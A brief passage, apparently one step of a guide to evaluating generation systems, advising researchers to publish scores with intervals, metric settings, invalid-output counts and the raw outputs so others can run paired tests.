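8. **Publish the outputs.** Give the score with its interval, the metric's version and settings, and the number of invalid outputs and how they counted. Nobody can run a paired test against an older system whose outputs are missing, which is why Evtikhiev and colleagues urge developers to release them.
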